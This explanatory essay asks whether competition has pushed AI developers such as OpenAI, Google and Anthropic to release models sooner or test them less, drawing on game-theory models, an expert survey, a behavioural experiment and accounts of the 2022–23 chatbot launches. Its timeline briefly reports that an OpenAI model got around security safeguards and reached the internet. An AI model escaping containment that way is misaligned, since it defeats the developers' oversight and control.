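# Frontier AI developers' release and safety decisions since 2022 as evidence of race pressure

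## What is race pressure, and why do release decisions bear on it?

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The handful of these companies sell similar products to the same customers and hire from the same small pool of researchers, so each has reason to care what the others release and when. *Race pressure* is the push on such a company to move faster, or take more risk, than it would if it knew its rivals were holding back.

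Much writing on AI risk takes this pressure for granted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, classes it as a "risk amplifier" because it leads companies to deploy systems before testing them adequately, which makes other dangers more likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts competitive deployment as one of several routes to catastrophe, but argues that each step along such a route needs its own argument. The same is true here. AI companies do compete, but whether competition made a particular company test less or launch sooner is a separate question that has to be checked against what the companies have done.

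Seven companies matter most. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Its partner Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI and builds OpenAI's models into its own products. Google develops the Gemini models. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, in 2021. Elon Musk started xAI, which makes Grok, in 2023. Meta, which owns Facebook, and the Chinese company DeepSeek are best known for *open weights*, which are model parameters that a developer publishes for anyone to download and cannot later recall.

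The main dates are these:

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public.
- **February 2023:** Google announces a rival chatbot, Bard, and Microsoft adds an OpenAI model to its Bing search engine.
- **21 July 2023:** Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, give the White House voluntary safety commitments.
- **20 January 2025:** DeepSeek publishes the weights of R1, a model that competes with the best American ones.
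- **February 2026:** Anthropic rewrites its safety policy and drops a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fall short.
- **12 September 2026:** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for slower progress. The four biggest AI labs endorse the idea within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.
- **Later in September 2026:** OpenAI pauses training of its most powerful models after one of them gets around security safeguards and reaches the internet.
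- **30 November 2026:** Anthropic announces that it has delayed training its next model, and OpenAI proposes limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported.

### One model, from training to release

A frontier model starts with *pretraining*, in which the developer trains it on a vast body of text and other data to give it the general abilities that later stages build on. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes this as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. Safety work can delay a model before pretraining even begins. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve security and *alignment* (making a model behave as its developers intend). In the meantime, UA.News reports,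 it moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security teams.

After pretraining, a model continues text fluently but follows instructions badly, so the developer trains it further on worked examples, human ratings and tasks with checkable answers. Some of this training makes the model more useful, and some teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. Both kinds use the same staff and computers.

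The next stage is *pre-release testing*, the evaluation of a model for dangerous abilities and faults before the developer offers it to users. Testers try, for example, to get the model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. If they succeed, the developer may have to retrain the model or add filters and then test again, so nobody can know in advance how long the stage will last. Developers can also easily shorten it, because customers can hardly tell a model tested for one week from one tested for ten. Customers can, however, read the *system card* (some companies call it a model card), the document that a developer publishes on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The developer usually also has a *safety framework*, a written policy on which abilities require which safeguards before training or release continues. Some frameworks contain a *competitor clause*, which lets the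 developer relax a requirement because of what rivals do.

A developer's engineers may use a model to write code and do research on its successor before release, sometimes long before. The developer can therefore keep a model from the public and still use it to work faster. Anthropic has begun an experiment in delaying some of this internal use. Lotz reports that after training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

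Developers can release a model in several ways. In a general release, anyone can sign up. In a *limited release*, only selected users get access to the finished model, so the developer loses sales but can correct mistakes while few people are exposed to them. A developer that publishes open weights permanently gives up that ability.

Of these points, outsiders can date only the release with any confidence. A sceptical blog post, techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. A launch is public to the day, usually comes with a system card, and can be compared with rivals' launches. Economists use the term *revealed preference* for what a person or company appears to want, judging by its choices rather than its statements. Release decisions are the best evidence of this kind that the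 industry produces. They are still hard to interpret, because a company that professes caution and launches anyway may have wanted to launch all along, or may have felt that a rival left it no alternative.

### The argument for race pressure

An early and careful statement of the argument came from inside the industry. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, wrote it at OpenAI, three years before ChatGPT. Reduced to its premises, it runs roughly as follows:

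1. A lead over rivals is valuable.
2. Safety work costs time and money.
3. A company that spends the time while its rivals do not falls behind them.
4. The companies would nonetheless prefer that all of them did the work.
5. **Conclusion:** each does less safety work than it would if it could count on the others, and all end up with less than they jointly prefer.

Suppose two developers have equally good models ready in March, and each would like two more months of testing. If both wait until May, neither gains an advantage. If only one waits, its rival has the new customers to itself for two months. Neither can be sure the other will wait, so both launch in March, although each would have preferred that both wait. Social scientists call this a collective action problem, and there are formal models of it.

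The first premise is uncertain. Askell and colleagues list the usual benefits of moving first: a company can keep its methods secret, make it hard for users to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and talent before others do. But they concede that these benefits may not exist in AI, because a latecomer can copy the leader's research, learn from its customers and wait until regulations are settled. Some studies of other industries also find that latecomers often do better. They therefore present their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, in which moving first brings at least a moderate advantage. They also doubt that the race has an end point. If companies compete only to stay ahead, the pressure depends on the gap between them, and a company far ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

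Few people would dispute the second premise. Testing, careful selection of data and research on social effects all take resources, and a cautious company may also give up products it judges too dangerous to sell. But safety also earns money. Buyers prefer products that work, accidents damage a company's reputation, and courts and regulators can make the company pay for harm. Askell and colleagues accept this but argue that these incentives appear weaker in AI than in most industries, because customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

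Whether competition lowers or raises safety standards depends on how strong these rewards are. In a *race to the bottom*, rivals lower their standards in turn because each fears losing to the others. In a *race to the top*, they raise them in turn because staff, customers or regulators reward it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and says that Anthropic set out to create a race to the top by getting AI companies to compete on safety.

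Statements from the companies give the third premise some support. OpenAI said that its September pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Anthropic's share prospectus, quoted by techtrenches.dev, warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The prospectus deserves more weight than an essay would, since a company that misleads investors faces legal consequences. But lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus. Neither company has put a figure on the loss.

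The fourth premise tends to get the least attention. Askell and colleagues believe that many companies would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society, and they point out that people with consciences run these companies and work in them. But if a company would have launched in March even without a rival, race pressure does not explain its haste.

### A strong thesis and a weak thesis

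Even if all the premises hold, they don't establish how much safety work competition removes. The *strong thesis* is that competition leaves developers no real choice about speed and safety, while the *weak thesis* is that it shifts their decisions but leaves them substantial choice.

The two theses differ on what one company can achieve alone. *Unilateral restraint* is a delay or safeguard that a developer adopts although its rivals have not agreed to match it. If the strong thesis is true, such restraint is close to pointless, because the careful company either abandons its caution or is overtaken by a less careful one, and the dangerous model arrives at about the same time. A new chief executive or a staff revolt would change little, and only a rule that binds all serious rivals at once could help. If the weak thesis is true, caution puts a company at a disadvantage that it can choose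 to accept, so it matters who runs the company and what its employees and customers will tolerate. Modest policies, such as shared testing standards, could also help by reducing that disadvantage, even if they did not cover every competitor.

Askell and colleagues give some reason to expect the weaker version. They name five conditions that help rivals cooperate: high trust, large shared gains from cooperation, small losses for a company that cooperates when the others don't, small gains for a company that cheats, and large shared losses if everyone cheats. Each condition can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and companies and governments can change some of them.

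Support for regulation does not tell the two theses apart, since a believer in either could want it. OpenAI has called for common industry standards so that companies which take longer to test and secure their systems do not suffer for it, Business Standard reports. That makes sense whether the disadvantage is crushing or merely annoying. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is more revealing, because he starts from the claim that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", as well as on the societies that govern it. Nobody who held the strong thesis could write the first half of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the hopeful part of this picture more than he argues for it, and the complaint seems fair. The head of an AI company has an obvious interest in believing that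 good builders make AI safe. (The strong thesis can be convenient too, for an executive with a hasty launch to excuse.)

One could also accept the weak thesis about companies and something closer to the strong thesis about countries. Amodei proposes *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown would probably not be enough. He still wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, followed by negotiations for an international deal.

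### How experts rate the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. One was "competitive dynamics", defined as a race among developers or "state-like actors" that makes the release of unsafe and error-prone systems more likely. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Of those asked, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place in September, October and November 2025.

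The experts rated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once for a future in which organisations and governments carry on as they are, and once for a future with "pragmatic mitigations", that is, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Competitive dynamics came out among the four risks with the highest mean severity:

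| Risk | Mean severity (1–5), business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |

The intervals overlap so much that the order among the four means little. The fall from 16.6% to about 7% is more interesting, but it is at most weak evidence against the strong thesis. It suggests that affordable measures could more than halve the danger, which would be surprising if competition were as compelling as the thesis claims. However, Saeri and colleagues say that their design cannot show whether the experts thought this risk was especially easy to reduce or whether a high rating had more room to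 fall. The experts also had to imagine the mitigations for themselves, and some may have pictured binding law, which a believer in the strong thesis would expect to work.

Only 68 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in competitive dynamics, and only nine in the whole sample said they worked at a frontier AI company. Saeri and colleagues caution that their experts have no track record as forecasters and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. The larger limitation for studying race pressure is that the experts estimated how much harm a race might do but weren't asked whether a rival had caused any particular company to release a model early or test it less. Few of them would have been in a position to know.

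In their written comments, the experts disagreed about how much choice companies have. One expected competition to push firms into releasing models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable", and compared them with car and chemical makers. Another thought that there were "very easy things industry can do to cool race dynamics", and suggested that developers set up a jointly owned insurer through which they could police one another. That expert was less certain about race dynamics between countries.

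## What would show that a rival, and not something else, drove a decision?

Formal models of AI races give the most exact accounts of what a rival changes, so they can help to show whether fear of a rival hurried a launch.

### Racing to the precipice

Much of this literature starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build a very powerful AI first. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

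A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. (This is less odd than it sounds. A laboratory can know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is.) All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it expects to gain εse/µ. Against this, it runs an extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. It stops trimming where the two are equal:

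s = µ / (en)

The teams choose full safety if µ, which measures how much skill matters in the race, is at least en, the level of enmity multiplied by the number of teams. Below that threshold, safety falls as enmity or the number of teams increases. It rises with µ, because a team gains little by cutting corners when differences in skill decide the race.

Teams that know more behave differently. If each knows its own capability, the weak ones have reason to gamble. If everyone knows everyone's, the leader looks at its lead over the runner-up and takes only as many precautions as that lead allows. With µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

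| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The percentages mean little in themselves, since nobody knows µ or e for the AI industry, but the directions of the effects are more interesting. Halving the enmity always lowers the risk, and ignorance is safer than knowledge in every row, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Extra teams raise the risk throughout the table, but at higher values of µ they can lower it if each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race.

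However, the model can't show that rivals were the reason a real company skipped precautions, because in the model competition is the only reason to skip them. Its teams gain nothing from speed except beating the others, so a team without rivals would always choose complete safety.

### Hold or ship

The difficulty is easier to see if we add numbers to the earlier example of two developers with finished models. Each can hold its model for more testing or release it now, and a higher number means a better outcome for that company.

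| Game | Both hold | Both ship | Ship alone | Hold alone | Would ship even if sure the rival will hold? | Would sign a binding deal to hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Assurance game | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Deadlock | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | Yes | No |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer gets a higher payoff by shipping, whether its rival holds back (5 instead of 4) or ships (2 instead of 0). Both therefore ship and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both held back.

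If the reward for shipping alone drops from 5 to 3, perhaps because customers have started to punish hasty launches, a company that trusts its rival to hold now prefers to hold too, and mutual trust is enough to keep both holding. If a company thinks its rival will hold with probability p, holding is worth 4p and shipping is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Holding is therefore better only when p is above two thirds, so a company that is 60% confident its rival will hold will still ship.

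In a deadlock game, each company would rather both ship than both hold. A joint slowdown would lower each company's payoff by 1.

In all three games, an outsider sees both companies launch. The games differ in what the companies would have done in other circumstances. The better test for race pressure is whether a company would accept a deal in which each side holds back only if the other does. Asking whether it would have shipped if its rival had held back is not sufficient, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have shipped then too, to take the rival's customers. Competition still drives that company, since it would gladly give up its own launch if the rival did the same.

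In these games, a rival influences a company's decision when its launch changes how much the company gains by shipping. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival's launch raises that gain from 1 to 2. In the assurance game, it turns a loss of 1 into a gain of 2. In deadlock, the gain is 2 either way. A chief executive in deadlock could sincerely complain about a rival's launch, which lowers the company's payoff from 6 to 5, but the launch would not explain why the company shipped.

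Political scientists have long used such games to study states. Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) puts the structure of the payoffs first among three sets of conditions that explain why states without a common government do or don't cooperate. But payoffs are preferences, which outsiders have to infer. When the leaders of AI companies say they would like to slow down together, that is only weak evidence against deadlock, because a company that expects no deal loses nothing by asking for one.

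The strong thesis depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. If the payoff for holding alone were 1.9 instead of 0, the first game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but a company with scruples could hold and lose almost nothing. Whether competition leaves a company any real choice therefore depends on how much worse off it is when it holds alone.

### Two states and a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses two states that must each decide whether to pause or to race towards *superintelligence*, AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all economically relevant work. The paper is a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe.

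Four quantities matter in their model: the gap in capability between the two states, the advantage W that the winner gains over the loser, the cost C of losing control of the AI, and the uncertainty σ about whether anyone can build it. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W. A state that pauses takes no risk, while a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, which costs both states C. Roussel and colleagues derive the 15% rather loosely from surveys of AI researchers. Four outcomes are possible:

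- **Safe Harmony:** Both states pause, because each fears a catastrophe more than it wants to win.
- **Preemption:** Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- **Trust:** Each will pause if it expects the other to, and race if it doesn't. This is the assurance game again.
- **Subversion:** The leader pauses, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake it and races.

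When two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ = 0.1, the preprint's formulas imply that both race if C is below about 1.6. If C is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, and between these values they are in the Trust world. So a state will pause whatever its rival does only if it thinks losing control would be at least almost nine times as bad as winning would be good. With σ at 0.2, the upper threshold falls to about 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the race. Subversion occurs only when the states are unequal. For example, if σ is 0.1 and the leader would win nine times in ten when neither cuts corners, then at C = 2 the leader pauses and the laggard races.

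Roussel and colleagues list several simplifications. Their states choose only once and cannot carry on with more caution, which is the option companies most often have. The comparison with companies is loose in any case, since a company that loses a race does not face subordination to a foreign power. Another simplification matters more for explaining launches. If both states race, each is exactly as likely to win as if both had paused, but they have added a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both therefore always prefer a joint pause to a joint race, so deadlock cannot arise. The same is true in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the same team would win, without the danger, if everyone took full precautions. Models like these explain how developers might fail to slow down together, but they assume that the developers want to.

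### An experiment with paired strangers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment that tested whether people respond to a rival as these models predict. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website where members of the public take part in studies for pay, and 340 of them finished. In the sample analysed, the average age was 28.5, and 44% of participants were South African. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5.

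Each participant ran an imaginary company in a race against one anonymous stranger. The game builds on a theoretical model from *To regulate or not* (2019), in which developers who ignore safety procedures move faster but risk a setback. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately, earning 2.4 units instead of 1 against a rival who chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 against one who chose Unsafe. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

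Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback at the end of the race, which would lose them everything they had earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Over nine rounds, the average length of the race, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. So players in the 10% group had nothing to gain from joint restraint, while those in the 60% and 90% groups had a lot to gain. Players in those two groups were also tempted to cheat, because one Unsafe round against a rival who always chose Safe was enough to win the whole prize at little risk.

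From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected the 90% group to play more safely than the 60% group, but the difference was negligible (0.03 standard deviations). They also expected participants' general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not. They added the 10% group after seeing the early results, and it differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect.

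The findings about rivalry come from unplanned analyses, in which a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either, that means a rise from 50% to about 65% to 70%. The preregistered regression, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, gives a weaker result. When the player had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing Unsafe were only 1.3 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe, and the estimate narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

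The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third (p = 0.048). But without a control for the player's first-round choice, the effect is smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates are slightly reversed, with those ahead more likely to choose it again.

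A greater difficulty is that every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't isolate a rival's effect. The groups differed only in the size of the setback risk. A group that developed its technology alone, or against a rival bound to choose Safe, would have shown how much of the 56% was due to competition. Some of it was surely due to something else, since Unsafe paid more in every round.

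How far do these participants stand in for companies? They were playing for a couple of pounds against someone they would never meet again, and a setback hurt nobody but themselves. The executives of an AI company know their rivals, meet them in the market year after year, answer to boards and courts, and can harm millions of people who had no say. It is hard to guess which way all this cuts. Higher stakes might make people more careful, or a larger prize might tempt them more. The experiment gives modest support to the idea that people answer a rival's risk-taking with their own, but its percentages tell us nothing about OpenAI or Google. (Han received funding for the research from the Future of Life Institute.)

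Fernández Domingos and Han recommend more transparency, so that companies feel less need to take the same risks as their rivals. The finding that knowledge makes races more dangerous concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities. Knowing that a rival is doing its safety work could well make a race safer.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the same game. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could still differ in how they responded to their opponents. Pham and colleagues warn that the game does not fully represent a real AI company, and some of their models could recite the rules while losing track of the score. Still, the result illustrates that an observer can't tell what prompts a player to take risks just from how often it takes them.

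### Other reasons to ship fast

At least five other explanations can account for a quick release. They overlap, but each leads one to expect something different:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Race pressure | The company brings its date forward when it learns of a rival's plans and relaxes when the rival slips. It hurries most when the gap is small. It would accept a binding joint delay. |
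| Ordinary profit-seeking | The company ships once it expects the product to earn more than it costs, even in markets where it has no close rival. It would refuse a joint delay that lost it sales. |
| Belief that gradual public release is safer | Releases are small, frequent and steady, whatever rivals do. The company studies how early users fare and slows down when they run into trouble. |
| Ambition | The haste continues when the company has a comfortable lead. Its leaders resist a joint delay even if it would cost them no money. |
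| Investor demands | Launches cluster before funding rounds, share listings and financial results. Companies that need less outside money hurry less. |
| Cheaper testing | Testing takes fewer days but covers as much as before. The change follows new tools or methods, and testers do not object to it. |

Profit-seeking is the hardest of these to separate from race pressure, because competition is part of how companies make money. Because safety work is somewhat profitable, Askell and colleagues expect even a company guaranteed to be first to do some of it, so race pressure can explain only a shortfall below that level. They also argue that drug companies, which gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom because they bear more of the cost of their failures. A careless AI launch may therefore be due to weak law, in which case a monopolist might have been just as careless.

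A developer can have reasons for a particular release schedule that involve no competitor. One is the belief that society adapts better to gradual release than to one large step. This belief is convenient for a company that wants to sell its products, but it can still be sincere. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a single developer, an attacker who looks for flaws in software and a defender who repairs them. The defender has to build and test a repair, while the attacker only has to exploit the flaw, so the same AI model speeds up the attacker more. Giving defenders early access was the developer's own best choice in 80–95% of simulated cases. The inputs are uncertain because they came from language models instead of an expert panel, but the analysis does show that staged access need not be a response to a rival.

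*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 launches by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found that shares of the companies most exposed to AI did better around those dates than shares of those least exposed. This suggests that investors welcome new models, but not that they would punish a developer for taking another month, since the study compares whole groups of companies. An investor may also demand speed because a rival is close, in which case the demand is an indirect form of race pressure. Ambition is similarly hard to separate from race pressure, since wanting to be first means wanting to beat someone.

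In these mixed cases, it can help to ask whether the people pushing for a quick launch would accept a delay if the rival delayed too. An investor who wants speed only because of the rival would accept, but one who wants revenue this year would not. Faster testing needs a different check, because it raises a question about the quality of the work rather than the motive for haste. A fall from ten weeks to two is alarming if the testers ran fewer tests, but unremarkable if they automated the old ones.

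### How much each kind of evidence is worth

Outsiders rarely get to observe what a company would have done under a binding deal. They have to work with what comes to light, and some of it is worth far more than the rest. For the question of whether a rival influenced one particular decision, a reasonable ranking from weakest to strongest is:

1. *Timing alone.* A launch that closely follows a rival's is what race pressure predicts, but a busy industry produces many such coincidences.
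2. *Anonymous accounts.* An insider may know the true reason. Readers, however, cannot tell whether the source was in the room, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk.
3. *Written policy.* A competitor clause proves that the company is prepared to respond to rivals. Unless the company invokes the clause, it does not prove that it did so on a given day.
4. *Sworn testimony.* Witnesses risk punishment if they lie, and lawyers can question them about details. But they usually speak years later, and often for one side of a lawsuit.
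5. *Internal documents that name a rival.* People who write to colleagues at the time of a decision have less reason to pose for the public. The best document of this kind records that someone asked for more testing and that a superior refused because of a rival.

A good document can still mislead. A manager who wants to ship for other reasons will find that a rival makes a handy argument.

Evidence at one end of this list is much stronger than evidence at the other, as some made-up but plausible numbers illustrate. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that a rival drove a company's decision to launch, then learn that the company launched within a few weeks of its rival, as Google and Microsoft did when both unveiled chatbots in February 2023. If such close timing occurs in 80% of the cases in which a rival was the cause and in 50% of the cases in which it wasn't, the probability that the rival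 was the cause rises only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%.

Suppose instead that we find a document in which an executive overrides a request for more testing and cites a rival. Such documents seldom surface, so the chance of finding one may be only 30% even if the rival was the cause. If something else was the cause, the chance might be 3%. Starting from even odds, the probability that the rival was the cause is then 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.03), or about 91%. The document is stronger evidence than the timing, though much less likely to turn up, because the strength of evidence depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is 10 for the document and 1.6 for the timing.

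The 50% for coincidence is plausible because, if the 29 launches in the stock-market study had fallen at random over three years, about half would have had another launch within two weeks before or after. Finding more close launches doesn't help much. Five would together be about as strong evidence as the one document (1.6 to the fifth power is about 10.5), but only if they were independent of one another. Usually they aren't, because whatever makes one pair of launches coincide, such as a new generation of chips, tends to make others coincide too.

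Missing evidence also lowers the probability that a rival drove the decision, though by different amounts. If no document turns up, the probability falls only from 50% to about 42%, because outsiders never see documents about most decisions. If no rival was about to launch when the company did, it falls to about 29%. Timing is therefore better for ruling out a rival as the cause than for showing that it was the cause.

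None of these figures is evidence for or against the strong thesis that companies had no choice. An executive who could have waited but preferred not to might write the same memo as one who had no alternative, so even a 91% chance that a rival mattered doesn't show how much choice the company had. Testing that requires looking at companies that waited while their rivals went ahead, and at how much waiting hurt them.

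## Did rivals' launches make Google, Microsoft and OpenAI release sooner?

People who say that AI companies hurry one another usually start with the winter of 2022–23, when Google and Microsoft both unveiled chatbots within ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Besides the dates, the evidence about these launches includes recollections from employees, some internal messages and a few replies from the companies.

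### ChatGPT and a rumour about Anthropic

In the autumn of 2022, some OpenAI employees were building what they called a "super-assistant", while John Schulman, a co-founder, was working separately on a chat interface. At one point, OpenAI considered releasing an assistant in March 2023 together with GPT-4, a more powerful model that it was still testing. But in mid-November, Sam Altman, the chief executive, heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to release one as quickly as possible. ChatGPT went public about two weeks later. This account comes from four unnamed people who spoke to Reuters for a June 2026 article, which Daily Sabah ran as *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*.

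If they are right, a rumour about a rival brought the launch forward by three or four months. But they were speaking three and a half years after the event, while the two companies were racing to list their shares. Schulman did not respond to a request for comment, and both companies declined to discuss the rivalry between their chief executives. A similar account in *The Atlantic* in November 2023, based on three people who had been at OpenAI, supports the story, although the two accounts may share some sources.

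OpenAI employees who spoke on the record did not mention Anthropic when they described the launch. In recollections for ChatGPT's second anniversary, carried by Techyes (2024), they said that about 10% of a small group of early testers used the chatbot every day. With two weeks of November left, Schulman made the final decision to launch, and the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans. One member recalled that much of the system already existed. In both this account and the anonymous one, OpenAI decided suddenly in mid-November and then rushed for two weeks, and Schulman may well have made the final call after Altman demanded a product. The accounts differ only on what prompted the decision, and employees celebrating an anniversary have little reason to credit a competitor.

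However, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI gave Microsoft a few weeks' notice before it began testing ChatGPT in public, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (2023). If "a few" means more than two, OpenAI was already planning a launch before the rumours reached Altman, and Anthropic changed the launch date by less than the four people remember.

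Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be so popular. Willison (2025) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, telling *Forbes* that none of the staff had been "that enamored" with it. Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a passage that Willison (2023) reproduces. ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. Many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch.

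Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in a video deposition that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). The deposition was part of *Musk v. OpenAI*, in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. When Toner made the same complaint publicly in 2024, OpenAI's new board replied that ChatGPT had been a research project and that the model behind it, GPT-3.5, had already been available for more than eight months.

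Toner testified under oath about who knew of the launch, not why it happened. The trial was unlikely to settle why. The Mendocino Voice reported that the judge told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety of AI". Piedmont Exedra reported that Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, described a company that had moved from research towards products, and that Natasha McCauley, another former director, spoke of the board's "buckets of concerns" about Altman. Neither attributed the timing of a launch to a competitor. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

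OpenAI probably had two motives for releasing ChatGPT. It already liked to release early versions to the public and learn from them, and on launch day Altman called ChatGPT an early demo and a research release. Launching it therefore seemed a small step, especially since outsiders could already use the underlying model. But the rumour about Anthropic is the best available explanation for the haste, because a belief in gradual release doesn't explain why a team would cancel Thanksgiving. The evidence for that explanation comes from anonymous sources.

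Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 and later said it had kept it from the public to do safety research. It launched Claude a few months after ChatGPT. In an assurance game, a rumour can trigger a launch even when the rival is holding back. It is doubtful that OpenAI was playing that game, since it had already been considering a launch in March. If OpenAI had known that Anthropic was holding Claude back, it might have launched a few months later.

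### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google had a comparable chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It announced LaMDA, a language model for conversation, in May 2021, but for more than a year it offered the public only small, restricted demonstrations. Employees later told Bloomberg that Google was wary of the technology's power and of the ethical problems of putting it into Search. A former employee said that before ChatGPT, Google's own engineers could struggle to get access to its most advanced models. Jeff Dean, who led AI research, told staff in December 2022 that Google had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose. Google's caution was partly self-interest, since a chatbot that made things up could damage people's trust in its search results.

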